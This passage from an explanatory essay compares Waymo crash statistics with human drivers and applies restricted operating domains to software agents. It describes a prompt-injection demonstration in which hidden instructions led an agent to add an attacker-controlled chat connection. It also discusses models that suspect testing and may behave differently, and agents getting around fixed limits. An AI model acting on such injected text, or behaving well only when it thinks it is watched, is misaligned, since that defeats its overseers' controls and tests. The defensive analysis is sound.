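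*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The study covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

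*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, based on insurance claims. Waymo also publishes running totals.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
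| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes |

The results depend only moderately on how researchers handle unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The reductions in insurance claims were still 86% and 90% compared with recent models with driver-assistance features, so older cars in the baseline don't explain the difference.

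The 68% figure from Teoh and colleagues combines results from four cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives an overall reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities makes little difference.

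The comparison has other, more important limitations. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage figures by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't adjust for this. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study, but human drivers would have been in only about one over 50 million miles.

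None of these studies isolates the effect of the restricted domain, because nobody has compared the same cars inside and outside it. The baselines also leave out freeways, so Waymo's lower crash rate isn't simply the result of avoiding them. Restricting the domain also can't make up for a weak system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

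### How far the idea carries over to software agents

The Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is the closest thing to a written domain for a software agent. An organisation fills one in for each workflow. The profile records the systems, types of data and countries involved, which actions the agent may take freely, only under certain conditions, or not at all, and what evidence would justify giving it more authority.

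The limits in such a document are easiest to enforce when they apply to the agent's own actions. A taxi company can't stop a child from running into the road, but a payment tool can reject every refund above 200, whatever the agent has read or decided. Developers can also back up a software environment and test the agent in a close copy of it.

Limiting what the agent reads is much harder. Text can lead a software agent to act outside its domain, whereas a sentence on a billboard can't make a self-driving car leave its city. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent add a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from a bot that the attackers controlled. The new connection expanded the agent's set of possible actions while it was running, and nobody at the organisation responsible for it had approved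 the change.

If an agent's permitted tools include a web browser, it can reach any public page, including pages that attackers wrote for it. Some tools also come from strangers. Reid and colleagues cite research on servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard called MCP. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to a fixed list of services and treating any web address an outsider supplies as information, never as an instruction to connect.

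Stopping safely can also be harder for software. A car that reaches the edge of its domain can often pull over, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a refund may have made the payment without recording it. The designer therefore has to plan a safe stopping point for each step. A list of permitted conditions works well for an agent with a few narrow tools, but it gives much less protection when an agent has open access to the internet, because other people control most of the conditions there.

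### Who governs the other agents

Two schemes from 2026 grade deployments by who sets the rules for the other actors. Reid and colleagues' scheme is for systems of several agents, while the Forum's also covers single agents.

| Reid and colleagues | World Economic Forum | What the organisation can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | Level 1: one organisation | It can still inspect, change or stop every agent |
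| Federated: several organisations share agreed rules | Level 2: several organisations on one platform | Inspect other organisations' agents, test the whole system alone, or cancel a deal by itself |
| Open: no shared rules bind everyone | Level 3: several platforms with no central authority | Rely on anyone to vouch for the other agents or settle a dispute |

At the first tier, an organisation has full control, so it can fix a problem once it finds one by changing permissions, combining all the logs or shutting everything down. But full control doesn't guarantee safety. The attack on Hugging Face happened even though OpenAI governed every agent that took part.

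At the second tier, restricting the environment requires other people's cooperation. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within a single company, a manager could cancel the order. In the marketplace, the seller may already have acted on the deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The participants can recover some control by agreeing on a cooling-off period, shared records that nobody can secretly alter, and joint tests of their agents.

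At the third tier, an organisation may not know whom another agent works for, or even whether it's dealing with an AI. Reid and colleagues see two options. The organisation can restrict its own agent to narrow goals and a few harmless actions, or it can keep a flexible agent and adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The systems that would support these standards are mostly immature and may be open to manipulation. For now, the first option is far easier for an organisation to carry out alone.

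The schemes define their middle category differently. The Forum's definition depends on whether the agents share a platform, while Reid and colleagues' depends on whether common rules bind them. Two firms whose agents work on separate platforms under a joint contract would count as federated but don't fit Level 2. Two departments of one company with different rules belong in Level 1, but Reid and colleagues could treat them as federated, because they count any unit with its own authority as an organisation. Reid and colleagues' test seems more useful for judging risk, since a shared platform offers no protection unless it enforces its rules.

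A deployment can also change tier without its owner noticing. Some customers may use their own agents to write to the refund desk, and Reid and colleagues warn that this adds an agent the shop doesn't control. The desk would then no longer fit the first tier, where it seems to belong when the shop runs the only agent. The shop should therefore plan for the third tier from the start, or limit what any message can make its agent do.

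### Tests that are simpler than the real setting

Developers usually test agents in simpler environments than the ones the agents will work in. Shavit and colleagues describe an early company that built an agent to troubleshoot cloud software and tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Good results on each skill don't show that the agent can combine them. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, and noted that rare, unexpected situations had similarly slowed the introduction of driverless cars.

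The gap is wider with several agents. Reid and colleagues explain that the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, that runs that start identically can end differently, and that some problems appear only after many rounds. Most existing tests reduce this complexity to keep the expense manageable. An organisation at the second or third tier also can't put its partners' agents in its own test system. It can build stand-ins for them, but the results depend on its guesses about how the real agents behave.

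Restricting the deployment can narrow this gap. If the refund agent has three tools and can reach only the shop's own records, the shop can build a test copy with the same tools and realistic records, then add slow replies, contradictory data and dishonest customers one at a time. Nobody could build a similar copy for an agent with access to the whole internet.

A model may recognise even a realistic copy of the environment as a test. Recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

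A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which would greatly weaken the evidence from testing. A thousand independent runs without a serious failure would normally show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 90% of runs and always behaved well in those. Only the other 100 runs would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they would establish only that its failure rate in that case is below about 3%.

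One response is to test the restrictions separately from the model's behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend having security testers play the part of the model and try to break out of its limits, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have tried. If the testers can't get past a payout cap, it should also hold in real use, unless the model can find a route they missed.

### Restriction and usefulness

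The main objection is that restriction removes much of what makes an agent useful. The Forum itself says that people who can script every step of a job need ordinary automation, not an agent. A refund agent that handles only obvious cases could be replaced by the two-line lookup table that ran the simplest refund desk. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose behaviour they can't describe in advance. Companies respond by narrowing the agent until it fits the assessment, which leaves mostly routine, procedural work.

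A company can often let an agent keep its tools but involve people more in its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (published by Columbia University's Knight Institute) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability and its environment. It describes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who only watches. The refund agent whose refusals were right only 60% of the time could propose refusals for a clerk to approve. If the clerk always judged correctly, the shop would save 6,000 on every 100 proposals, so it would gain overall if each review cost less than 60.

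Developers can also widen a system's scope in stages. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. The Forum similarly wants organisations to decide in advance what results would justify giving an agent more authority.

Stages with higher stakes need more evidence. Suppose the shop starts with refunds of up to 20, and a serious error costs at most the amount of the refund. A run of 300 refunds with no serious error would put the error rate below about 1%, which limits the average loss to about 0.20 per refund. To raise the cap to 200 and keep the same limit on losses, the shop would need about 3,000 refunds without a serious error. Even then, small refunds might be a poor guide to large ones, which attract more fraud, much as Waymo's record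 in Phoenix couldn't show how safe its cars would be in Austin. The shop should therefore raise the cap gradually and start a new count each time.

Better agents can also make some restrictions unnecessary. If 90% of the refund agent's refusals were correct, 100 refusals would save 9,000 and cost 3,000. Forbidding them would then lose the shop 6,000, as much as it saved when the agent was less accurate. But Shavit and colleagues warn that fixed restrictions may become less effective as agents become more capable, because a better agent may also be better at getting around them. The shop therefore needs to retest its payment limits whenever it changes the model, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.
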